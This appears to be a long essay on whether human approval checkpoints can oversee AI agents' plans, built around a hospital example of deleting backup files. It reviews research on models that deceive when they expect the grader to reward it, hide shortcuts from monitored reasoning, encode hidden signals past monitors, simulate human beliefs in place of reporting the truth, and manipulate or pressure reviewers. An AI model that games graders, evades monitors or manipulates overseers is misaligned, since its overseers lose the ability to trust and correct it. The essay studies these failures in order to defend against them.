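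A model that acts to satisfy its grader, the automatic process that scores it, behaves just like one that acts to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who demand honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leaders demand that the task be finished. Both copies then got a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, though finishing meant using it.

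| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the other when it believed honesty scored well, but far less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested only the first condition would have concluded that training had improved its character. The gap also widened in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to avoid bad consequences.

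The later versions also sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and the law on questions of coding style with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to authority. The trend was clear on some tests and weak on others, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tried. They did not test plans or human reviewers. Released models also go through safety training that these versions lacked.

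Even so, the finding is relevant to Ngo's proposed measure. In this run, modeling the grader apparently increased the model's reward enough for the habit to grow. If the habit carries over to approval checkpoints, the model will write plans to suit what it thinks the reviewer checks. This would do little harm if the reviewer checks the right things, but a lot if the reviewer looks only at the projected saving.

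Training can also teach a model to leave things out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it makes while working out an answer. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its writing. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

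If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so reading its reasoning remained worthwhile, but less so than before. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions stayed about constant. This supports the penalty as the cause of the drop in mentions, though the comparison covers only two runs.

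Suppose a developer trains the next model to avoid writing plans like the ones users have rejected. If users reject plans that disclose a risky step, the model can improve its score either by no longer taking the step or by taking it and leaving it out of the plan, and training rewards both. Developers should be wary of training models on approval decisions unless they can also check what the agent did afterward.

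### Rewarding plans for something other than approval

One response is to stop rewarding approval. Gregory (2023), in *Suggestion for safe AI structure (Curated Transparent Decisions)*, proposed training a system to write out chains of reasoning and scoring them on accurate facts, sound logic and completeness. The system would get full marks for an honest plan that nobody would carry out, so it would have no reason to hide the bad parts. But Gregory soon noticed that people who keep getting monstrous plans will start choosing their questions to avoid them, which brings the selection pressure back. Somebody would also have to judge whether a plan is complete, and a reviewer may not notice that a fact about backups is missing.

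Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give a more developed reply in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They accept that overseers will make mistakes and try to limit how far training can exploit those mistakes. MONA turns an idea close to Christiano's approval-directed agents into a training method.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action for the total reward it leads to:

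reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

An early action that earns nothing by itself can still pay off if it makes a later step easier to score well on. MONA removes the later rewards and puts an overseer's judgment in their place:

reward now + the overseer's estimate of how useful this step will be

The overseer judges each step without seeing how it turns out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

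Suppose that during training the hospital's agent happens to rename the backup folder "old copies", and the records manager later approves deleting it. Ordinary training would credit the renaming with the later success and make it more likely next time. Under MONA, the reward for the renaming depends only on how much the overseer valued it at the time, which is probably not at all. This works even if she doesn't suspect a trick, as long as she sees no particular value in the new name.

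This also makes the search smaller. If the agent has 100 options at each of three steps, ordinary training in effect selects among a million sequences, some of which may combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful plan. MONA selects among 100 options at a time.

### How MONA performed

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three artificial settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which made it easy to write a program that passed them. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than the MONA model during training but did worse on a separate set of good tests.

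The second setting resembles the approval problem more closely. A model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten version. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten version.

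The model with ordinary training learned to signal an applicant's nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's debts as very low relative to her income. For an English applicant with identical figures, it wrote that her expenses left very little disposable income. The monitor did not detect this, and the model scored higher than is possible without information about nationality. The MONA model got about the best score possible without that information, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

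This looks like the Google case, but the cause may differ. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still used the hidden code. They suspect the original model already tended not to mention nationality. Ordinary training therefore produced a hidden signal in that run without the penalty, because the signal led to reward one step later.

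The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game after the first box. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then score with both, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box as intended. Even when the researchers added a lot of random error to the overseer's estimates, they could still find a planning distance at which the agent did well without cheating.

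A fourth experiment, in which agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training never converged on the collusion that MONA was meant to prevent. All the tests were small, and the two with language models lasted only two steps.

The most useful result for designing a checkpoint came from a variation on the loan task. The researchers replaced the overseer's estimate with a seemingly better measure, in which a fixed copy of the model completed the task from the agent's summary and the agent's approval depended on the outcome. Hidden use of nationality came back, because the copy responded to the tone of the summary. Approval had limited cheating only while it depended on how the step looked in advance.

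A human reviewer at a checkpoint meets this condition automatically because she decides before the agent acts. But developers could still violate it later by rewarding the agent for approved plans that produced good measured results. In the hospital example, this would reward any plan that cut the bill before anyone needed a backup.

### The limits and the cost

MONA still selects for approval. It prevents training from rewarding tricks that need two or more steps to work, but an agent can still learn to take a single step that looks better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a chatbot that agrees with its user because users rate agreement highly. They also note that letting the agent explain a step before the overseer rates it can make the problem worse.

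This is a serious limit for approval checkpoints, because writing a plan and having it approved can be a single step. If the overseer rates a whole plan at once, a misleading phrase on page one and a harmful action on page nine belong to the same step, and MONA offers no protection. The researchers advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. The records manager might rate the method for finding duplicates, then the list it produces, then the deletion. She could still use the plan to see how the parts fit together, but the training would reward each part separately.

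The agent might also still use multi-step tricks, because it could stumble on one whose first step happens to earn approval, or bring one from its earlier training. In 2020, Ngo questioned short-sighted training on related grounds, warning that a model can learn to plan ahead internally even when its training doesn't reward planning.

The drawback is that an agent learns nothing from successes its overseer couldn't foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a mistake and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They proved that a MONA agent does at least as well as an expert whose judgment supplies the approval, and as well as possible if that judgment is perfect. Both results assume that the agent learns its task perfectly. In practice they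 expect MONA to produce lower measured performance than ordinary training. They advised against using it for the systems of early 2025, whose cheating they thought developers could still detect and correct.

That advice depends on how much cheating goes unseen, and the o3 and Google results suggest that cheating has become harder to see in some kinds of training. Giving up a few brilliant ideas is a small loss when the plans are about deleting medical records, but it might defeat the purpose of a system meant to discover new drugs.

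The overseer could recover some of the lost ideas by asking a better judge, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on how well a step will work. But traders in the loan example might notice nationality hidden in the summary and bet that the agent would score well because of it. The overseer would see a confident forecast, approve the step and reward the trick without learning why the traders bet on it.

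## How people can judge a plan they could not have made

An overseer who can't follow a plan will usually start by asking the agent to explain it. The explanation may not help her judge the plan, even if the agent is honest and has never been rewarded for winning approval.

### What an honest preview leaves out

In *Superintelligence 15*, Grace imagines an AI that mostly understands what people value and sincerely tries to describe what its plan will bring about. It can't describe the whole future in one conversation, so it has to summarize. Since it mostly understands people, any flaw in the plan will be subtle, and the listener will notice it only if the AI points out the relevant detail. The AI can do that only if it knows about the detail and suspects that somebody might object. If it is wrong about what people value, it won't know which details to mention.

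Suppose the hospital's agent knows ten facts about each of the 38,212 files it wants to delete, such as the file's size and when someone last opened it. A readable plan has room for perhaps twenty of those 382,120 facts. The agent will probably ask about the folder called ARC2 if it is unsure whether anyone needs it. But if it has learned that a second copy is always waste, it will report the saving and leave out that a program writes to ARC2 every night. The records manager would have known from that fact that the folder holds backups.

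She can protect herself by asking questions the agent didn't raise. The hospital could keep a standing list of questions for every deletion, beginning with which scans will have only one copy left. But people write such lists after accidents, so the lists mostly cover mistakes already made. Her questions also help only if the agent's answers reflect the information it has.

### The diamond in the vault

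Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) used a thought experiment to show why this is hard to guarantee in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). An AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery.

The AI uses a model that takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate how good samples of this predicted footage look, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The AI then searches for the actions whose predicted footage should get the best rating, and carries them out.

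The owner can follow some sequences of actions, but others are so complicated that she can judge them only by the predicted footage. One of these might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. Both produce footage of a diamond on its pedestal, so she would rate them the same. Extra cameras would make the trick harder, but the AI would then search for ways to fool all of them, and Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on its failing to find one.

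To predict the false picture, the predictor must have calculated, in some form, that something would happen to the camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered adding a reporter, a component that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can't train it on cases that fool them, because they would mark wrong answers as correct. They would have to train it on easy cases, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that its answers remain truthful in hard ones.

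Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal information into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator locates the diamond and reports whether it is on the pedestal. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
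|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond openly | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief takes it and leaves an obvious fake picture | A clumsy fake | No | No |
| The thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

Training covers only cases like those in the first three rows, where the two reporters give the same answers, so it doesn't favor the honest one. If the people labeling the cases make a mistake, training favors the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake.

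The records manager could ask the hospital's agent whether its plan would destroy any backups. A human simulator would give the answer she would reach herself from the list of folders. She would take this as confirmation, though it would add nothing to what she already believed.

ARC wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so one conceivable failure was enough to reject a proposal. The vault example therefore doesn't show that real models become human simulators. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that a model would more naturally learn to translate, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening.

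ARC hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's call for solutions soon after the report, describes the problem as unsolved in the worst case, because ARC could still describe a way that every training method it had thought of would fail. The research group EleutherAI later took up the problem. According to its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common approach is still some version of asking the model what it thinks, and nobody has a sure way to find out what a model knows that people don't.

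Another idea was to keep one sensor hidden from the system and use it only to check the others. This is easier in a hospital than in the vault. The backup program keeps its own log, and if the agent can't write to that log, the records manager can look up ARC2 there without relying on anyone's summary.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Yudkowsky thinks no amount of checking would be enough for the most valuable plans. In *AGI ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI much more intelligent than people, he argues that such an AI will consider options that people never think of, and that its plans will take effect in a world that people only partly understand. A plan that people couldn't have made depends on something they don't know, so they can't use their own knowledge to work out everything it will do.

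Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner. A person in the thirteenth century could study a complete and accurate design for one and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on physics that nobody knew at the time. The person would have this difficulty even if the designer were honest. Yudkowsky concludes that no plan from such an AI could be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before it is carried out.

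Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that in practical research and development, checking is much easier than producing in nearly every field. Christiano, who co-wrote the vault example, added that the point wasn't central to his hopes and that his own research deliberately focuses on cases where almost everything goes wrong.

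The disagreement has continued in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a later post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The post attributes much of the difference between his expectations and Christiano's to their views on whether checking is generally easy, although some readers thought it misdescribed Christiano's view.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 and 97 work. Some parts of a plan are similarly easy to check. If the agent claims that two scans are identical, software can compare them. The claim that nobody will ever need the second copy is harder to check, because a single exception anywhere in the hospital would make it false. Much of an expert's knowledge is often knowing where to look, and a reviewer needs that knowledge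 to find an exception.

Engineers also check things by trying them. A buyer can find out whether a computer chip works by running it, even if she could never understand the design. But the reviewer of an irreversible plan has to decide before anyone carries it out. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for such plans, where Christiano's appeal to ordinary research and development is weakest.

Careful experts can also miss errors in honest work. For eleven years, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof that four colors are enough for any map, until someone found the flaw. The Indian Express's *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes how referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, and could not certify all of it. Hales then looked for a way to check it by computer.

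Judging a plan by how well it is written is a common shortcut that AI has made less reliable. The mathematician Terence Tao said in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that bad mathematicians used to write mathematics badly too, which warned readers to be careful, and that AI has broken this signal. A records manager can no longer assume that a clear, well-organized plan comes from someone who understands the archive.

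A plan designed to hide a flaw is even harder to check. A supporter of Christiano's view could answer that a convincing fake is often harder to make than the real thing. That is probably true of a chip that the buyer will test, but much less true of a plan that a reviewer will only read.

### What the Riemann proof had that a plan lacks

In November 2026, mathematicians certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's AI, Claude, to produce it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the proof would be far too long for anyone to check on paper. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm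 Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him acknowledging that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

The communities that maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Their announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), sets out four conditions that the proof met:

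- The statement to be proved is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where specialists had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found for themselves.
- The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
- Every step of the proof is valid, according to several separate checking programs.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled, and that one independently written checker accepted the complete proof in less than half an hour. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose model had found the proof, but the result depended on small, strict programs, not on Claude's opinion. Different people had written these programs in different languages, so a bug in one was unlikely to appear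 in the others.

People can therefore rely on some work that they could not have produced or followed. They could rely on this proof because they had written down exactly what they wanted proved before it existed. Nobody can define "the hospital is better off" that precisely. Yudkowsky's argument was about what a plan will do in the world, so this success does not refute most of it.

Even in mathematics, the text that people read may not match what the computer checked. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, together with Lean code, which a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the code did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models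 may have found two different proofs. The mismatch probably did no harm, but anyone who trusted the paper because the code had passed was trusting an argument the computer had not checked.

The same thing could happen at a checkpoint if the records manager approves a written summary and the agent then runs a script. The software should first confirm that the script will delete exactly the files on the list she approved.

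### Checking the requirements instead of the plan

In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as Davidad, proposes that when plans are too complex for people to check, people check two other things, both written in a formal language they can read: a description of how the relevant part of the world works, and the safety requirements that any plan must meet. A powerful AI would search for a plan and for a proof that the plan meets the requirements. A simpler program, itself proved correct, would check that proof. The proposal assumes that requirements are much simpler than plans.

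If this worked, it would also reduce the problem of selection for approval, because the AI would search for plans that meet the requirements, whatever people thought of the plans.

The hospital could use a small version of this today by requiring that every scan still exist on at least two separate storage systems after any deletion. Software can test this for all 38,212 files, and the test would block the deletion of the backups even if nobody knew what ARC2 was. The rule that files must exactly match another copy would have allowed the deletion. But somebody still has to think of the better rule, and even that rule doesn't protect scans under a legal hold.

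Dalrymple's full proposal is far more ambitious, and he acknowledges that the absence of a catastrophe is still hard to specify. No one could prove that bad luck won't cause one, so he aims to guarantee a limit on its probability. A reader commenting on his post doubted that software could examine so many possible states of the world. Grouping similar states makes the task manageable but less precise. Dalrymple replied that the limits would still be valid, though they might be too loose to justify a plan, in which case nobody would use the plan. He agreed that existing methods won't scale well, and said that the hard part is building a good enough description of the world.

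Another reader asked how anyone could formally rule out AI-driven persuasion that leaves people effectively insane. Dalrymple answered, in part, that the AI would have to treat human behavior as largely unpredictable, which should steer it away from plans that depend on changing people's minds. The reader was not convinced that this would work without also preventing the AI from doing anything useful.

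### Critics and their blind spots

When nobody can write the requirement beforehand, a second AI, the critic, can look for flaws in the plan. A person can often confirm a specific harm even when she can't easily confirm that the plan is harmless. If the critic flags that the backup program writes to ARC2 every night, the records manager can verify that in a minute. She learns less if the critic finds nothing, because it may have missed a flaw.

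*Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* describes how an agent could include such critics. The software gives the plan to a fresh copy of the model, which hasn't seen the discussion that produced the plan, and asks how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect might be. Other fresh copies estimate how likely each problem is, and the software averages their answers. If a problem is serious and likely enough, the agent revises the plan or asks a person. Developers would have a commercial reason to build this process, because reviewing plans for effectiveness would work in much the same way.

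The post proposes this method but does not test it, and it warns of several problems. The copies share the model's blind spots, a plan can carry planted instructions to its reviewers, and a model can be fooled in many of the ways a person can. Developers will also be tempted to weaken a reviewer that rejects too many plans. The post cites one encouraging result, in which a system that had OpenAI's GPT-4 explore and evaluate several lines of reasoning raised its success rate from 4% to 74% on the game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Anyone can tell whether an answer to that puzzle is right, but there is seldom such a clear test for a plan.

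Extra critics are much less useful when they share blind spots. If five critics each miss 20% of bad plans and their mistakes are independent, only about 0.03% of bad plans, or one in 3,000, will get past all five. But if half of each critic's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, about 10% of bad plans will get past them all, and adding more critics will hardly lower that figure. Extra critics also raise more false alarms. If each one wrongly objects to 5% of good plans, and these mistakes are independent, at least one of the five will object to about 23% of good plans.

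A rough test using data from Anthropic's August 2026 study of permission prompts suggests that the dangerous commands an AI reviewer misses are also harder for people to spot. The human testers refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 6 of the 116 it missed (5.2%). If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they should have caught about 16 of those 116. The difference is probably too large to be chance.

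The testers did not see the automated reviewer's opinion, so this doesn't measure how well people do with an AI's help. The supplier-invoice experiment comes closer to measuring that. Volunteers refused more unsafe requests when software showed them the combined effect of the agent's actions than when they saw only a short description. But that software had a record of what the agent had done. If a critic reads only the agent's plan, its task is harder because it has no way to detect what the agent left out.

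Designers can go further and use separate systems to propose plans and to assess them, as in Eric Drexler's open agency model (2023). Developers can then reward the assessor for accuracy, whether or not the plan passes. Yudkowsky objects that sufficiently intelligent systems could cooperate against the people using them. In his example, an AI that secretly wants to make staples designs a machine, and an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips checks the design. The designer offers the checker half the universe in return for approving it. The two could make such a deal without communicating only if each could reason reliably about the other's code, which Yudkowsky says is beyond systems of human-level intelligence.

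Today the more likely failure is that the agent and its automated reviewer make the same honest mistake. Both may take "clean up" as permission to delete, because they learned the phrase from similar text. Using models from different companies should help a little, but giving the reviewer different information should help more. Ten reviewers that read only the plan could all miss the purpose of ARC2, while one with access to the backup log would probably find it.

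### Simulations and trial runs

A simulation lets people see a plan's predicted results before anyone carries it out. But the footage in the vault example is also a simulation, and it looks perfect while the thief steals the diamond. Dalrymple would therefore use people's reactions to simulated results only to discover safety requirements they forgot to write down, not to choose the plan.

A trial run avoids this weakness because people can see what actually happens. But a small, safe trial may differ from the real thing in the way that matters. Yudkowsky argues that a very capable AI may behave well in safe conditions but not once it can do irreversible harm. Christiano agrees that the first truly dangerous attempt has to go right, but thinks people can learn a great deal from experiments before then.

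As a trial, the hospital's records manager could have the agent move the duplicates out of reach for a month and see whether anyone complains. This would probably reveal a department that still opens the files. It would almost certainly not reveal that the duplicates are backups, because people need backups only when the main archive fails. If the archive fails about once every ten years, the chance of a failure during the trial is less than 1%. It would be better to copy part of the archive to a test system, erase that copy, and try to restore it using only the files that the plan would keep. The attempt would fail the same day, while the real backups were still in place.

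## Persuasion by the system that wrote the plan

A trial restore gives the records manager a result that the agent didn't write. But most of what she knows about a plan comes from the agent's description of it. The third objection to approval requirements is that a capable system can use this description to persuade her to approve a plan she should refuse.

The agent can influence her by informing her, choosing which true facts to stress, deceiving her or pressuring her. The table shows what it might write in each case about ARC2, the backup folder it proposes to delete.

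| Kind of influence | What the agent might write |
|---|---|
| Informing | "ARC2 holds exact copies of 19,000 scans. A program writes to it every night, so it may be a backup." |
| Selective emphasis | "ARC2 holds exact copies of 19,000 scans. No member of staff has opened it in three years." |
| Deception | "The storage team confirmed that ARC2 is not a backup." (Nobody asked the storage team.) |
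| Pressure | "The contract renews at 5 p.m. Every other department has approved its deletions, and any delay takes money from patients." |

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a 2026 Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons and lets them think, while manipulation bypasses their ability to reason. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. The study lists eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, pressure to conform, false promises and false urgency. Coercion is different because it takes options away. The agent would be coercing the records manager if it locked her out of the archive until she agreed.

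Selective emphasis is the hardest of these to detect. Every sentence in the plan is true, so checking the facts finds no errors, and any plan short enough to read leaves out almost everything. An agent may do this unintentionally if its training favored plans that people approved. Selective emphasis becomes persuasion when the agent leaves out something it had reason to think would change the reviewer's mind, and the reviewer can't tell from the text whether that happened.

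### Why she can't simply ignore the explanation

Informed approval requires an explanation, and usually only the agent can give one. The explanation helps the records manager understand the plan, but it also lets the agent influence her. She could read only the agent's list of files, but she couldn't learn from 38,212 file names how the agent identified duplicates or what the hospital would lose if it was wrong.

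The lessons and quizzes that Schulman proposed worsen this dilemma, because the system seeking approval would both teach and test her. If the agent wrongly teaches her that ARC2 holds redundant copies and then asks what ARC2 holds, she can pass by repeating the mistake. The hospital's storage engineers could write a better quiz, but they would have to study the plan first.

### The argument, premise by premise

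The argument that a persuasive agent defeats the checkpoint needs four premises:

- The agent can change what the reviewer decides.
- It has a reason to do so.
- The reviewer relies on its account of the plan.
- Nothing except her refusal would stop the plan.

If all four premises hold, the checkpoint offers little protection beyond the agent's own good behavior. Whether the agent has a reason to influence the records manager depends on its goals and training. Experiments would have to show how far it can change her decision. The other two premises describe the hospital's procedures, which the hospital can change. If software blocks any deletion that would leave a scan on fewer than two storage systems, the backups will survive even if the agent completely convinces her.

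The argument is therefore strongest where nobody has an independent source of facts and no rule limits the action, as when a manager fires an employee because of an agent's summary of that employee's work. It is much weaker for deleting files, as long as somebody has set up the software properly.

### The AI-box role-plays

Some people think persuasion alone is enough, because a sufficiently intelligent AI could talk anyone into anything. In 2002 Yudkowsky tried to demonstrate this by playing the AI himself. A volunteer acted as the gatekeeper of a sealed computer, and the two exchanged typed messages for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper didn't let the "AI" out, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. He won both, and later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

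The players agreed to reveal nothing but the outcome, so nobody else knows what persuaded the gatekeepers. The winning argument might have been one that would also work on a hospital administrator, or it might have been about the game itself, such as the good that a surprising result would do. The results also don't show whether an AI could use the same method, or whether most gatekeepers would have resisted it. Yudkowsky called them "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they do give people reason to be less confident that no words could ever change their mind.

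The rules he suggested after the second game also exclude most of what a good checkpoint provides. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the players pretend the week has passed and resume the conversation at once. The gatekeeper can't consult real friends, and the person playing the AI makes up the results of any test. The rules thus leave the gatekeeper with no independent information, a limit that a hospital doesn't have to impose on its reviewers.

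### Experiments on changing people's opinions

Published experiments provide much better evidence. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4 for ten minutes. In half of the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

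With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with its side by 81% compared with a human opponent who had no such information. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 26% to 161%. When GPT-4 and the human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which could easily be chance.

Personal data seemed to make GPT-4 more persuasive, but a correction weakened that conclusion. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported that the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without the data gave a P value of 0.07, not 0.04, which missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. GPT-4's advantage over humans stands, but it is uncertain how much of it came from the data.

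A much larger study suggests that personal data matters little. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Giving the models information about the participants added less than half a point to the effect on average, on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement. Telling a model to use facts and evidence helped more, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

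The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. About 81% were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.

One method selected directly for approval. A model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would persuade best. In open models, whose weights anyone can download, this moved opinions by another 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a side effect of making so many claims. If so, an agent that fills its plan with factual claims to win approval may mislead the reviewer without intending to.

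Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with strong human competitors. The competitors included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its advantage seemed to come from the volume of its claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

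Listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. This is a problem for any checkpoint that asks reviewers whether they feel well informed.

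### From opinions to actions

A reviewer makes a decision that has consequences rather than rating a plan from 0 to 100, and a change of opinion may not change what she decides. Researchers have therefore begun to measure what people do.

In their final experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with an unrelated chat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

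*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), describes two experiments with 14,779 people. After a short conversation with an AI, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address in one experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the other. The conditions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. For example, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign.

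Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro pursue a hidden goal in conversations about investments, health supplements and public policy. Across nine studies with 10,101 people, they compared the model with a set of cards that also argued for one side. In the investment studies, people who talked with the model were more likely to stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy. In the other two areas, the model did not significantly change what people did with their money.

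In the policy conversations, manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had the hidden goal but was told not to deceive. A higher rate of cues did not reliably lead to more success. A filter that searches plans for guilt, fear and false urgency would therefore miss much of what persuades people.

All of these models had instructions to persuade. An agent can also try to persuade unprompted. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a model pressured the maintainer of a real software project to approve its code, but the maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

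### The closest experiment to judging a plan

A plan to delete backups is a mistake regardless of how anyone feels about it, whereas political opinions and donations have no correct answer. The experiment most like plan review is therefore a quiz. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten questions, each with two options. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew that the advice might be unhelpful.

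| Who advised the quiz takers | Correct answers when the adviser argued for the right option | Correct answers when the adviser argued for the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| A paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Honest advice from Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points, and deceptive advice lowered it by 15.1 points.

These figures can be used to estimate roughly when an agent's explanation is worth hearing. In the earlier example, nine plans in ten are good and gain 10 each, while the tenth is bad and loses 50. Suppose the agent always argues for approval and sways the records manager as much as Claude swayed the quiz takers. She would then approve 12.2 percentage points more of the good plans, gaining about 1.1 per plan reviewed, and 15.1 points more of the bad ones, losing about 0.76. Hearing the agent would still produce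 a small net gain, but if more than about 14% of the plans were bad, she would do better to decide without hearing it.

The real figures will differ. A quiz taker can answer a trivia question from memory, whereas the records manager might do far worse than 70% with no explanation. She also has access to records, while the researchers banned quiz takers from searching the web. But the calculation shows that an explanation can help on most plans and still do harm overall, because the bad plans do the most damage.

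Quiz takers also grew more suspicious of Claude with experience. After staying at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no clear difference. A reviewer who catches an agent misleading her will probably trust it less afterward, even when it is right.

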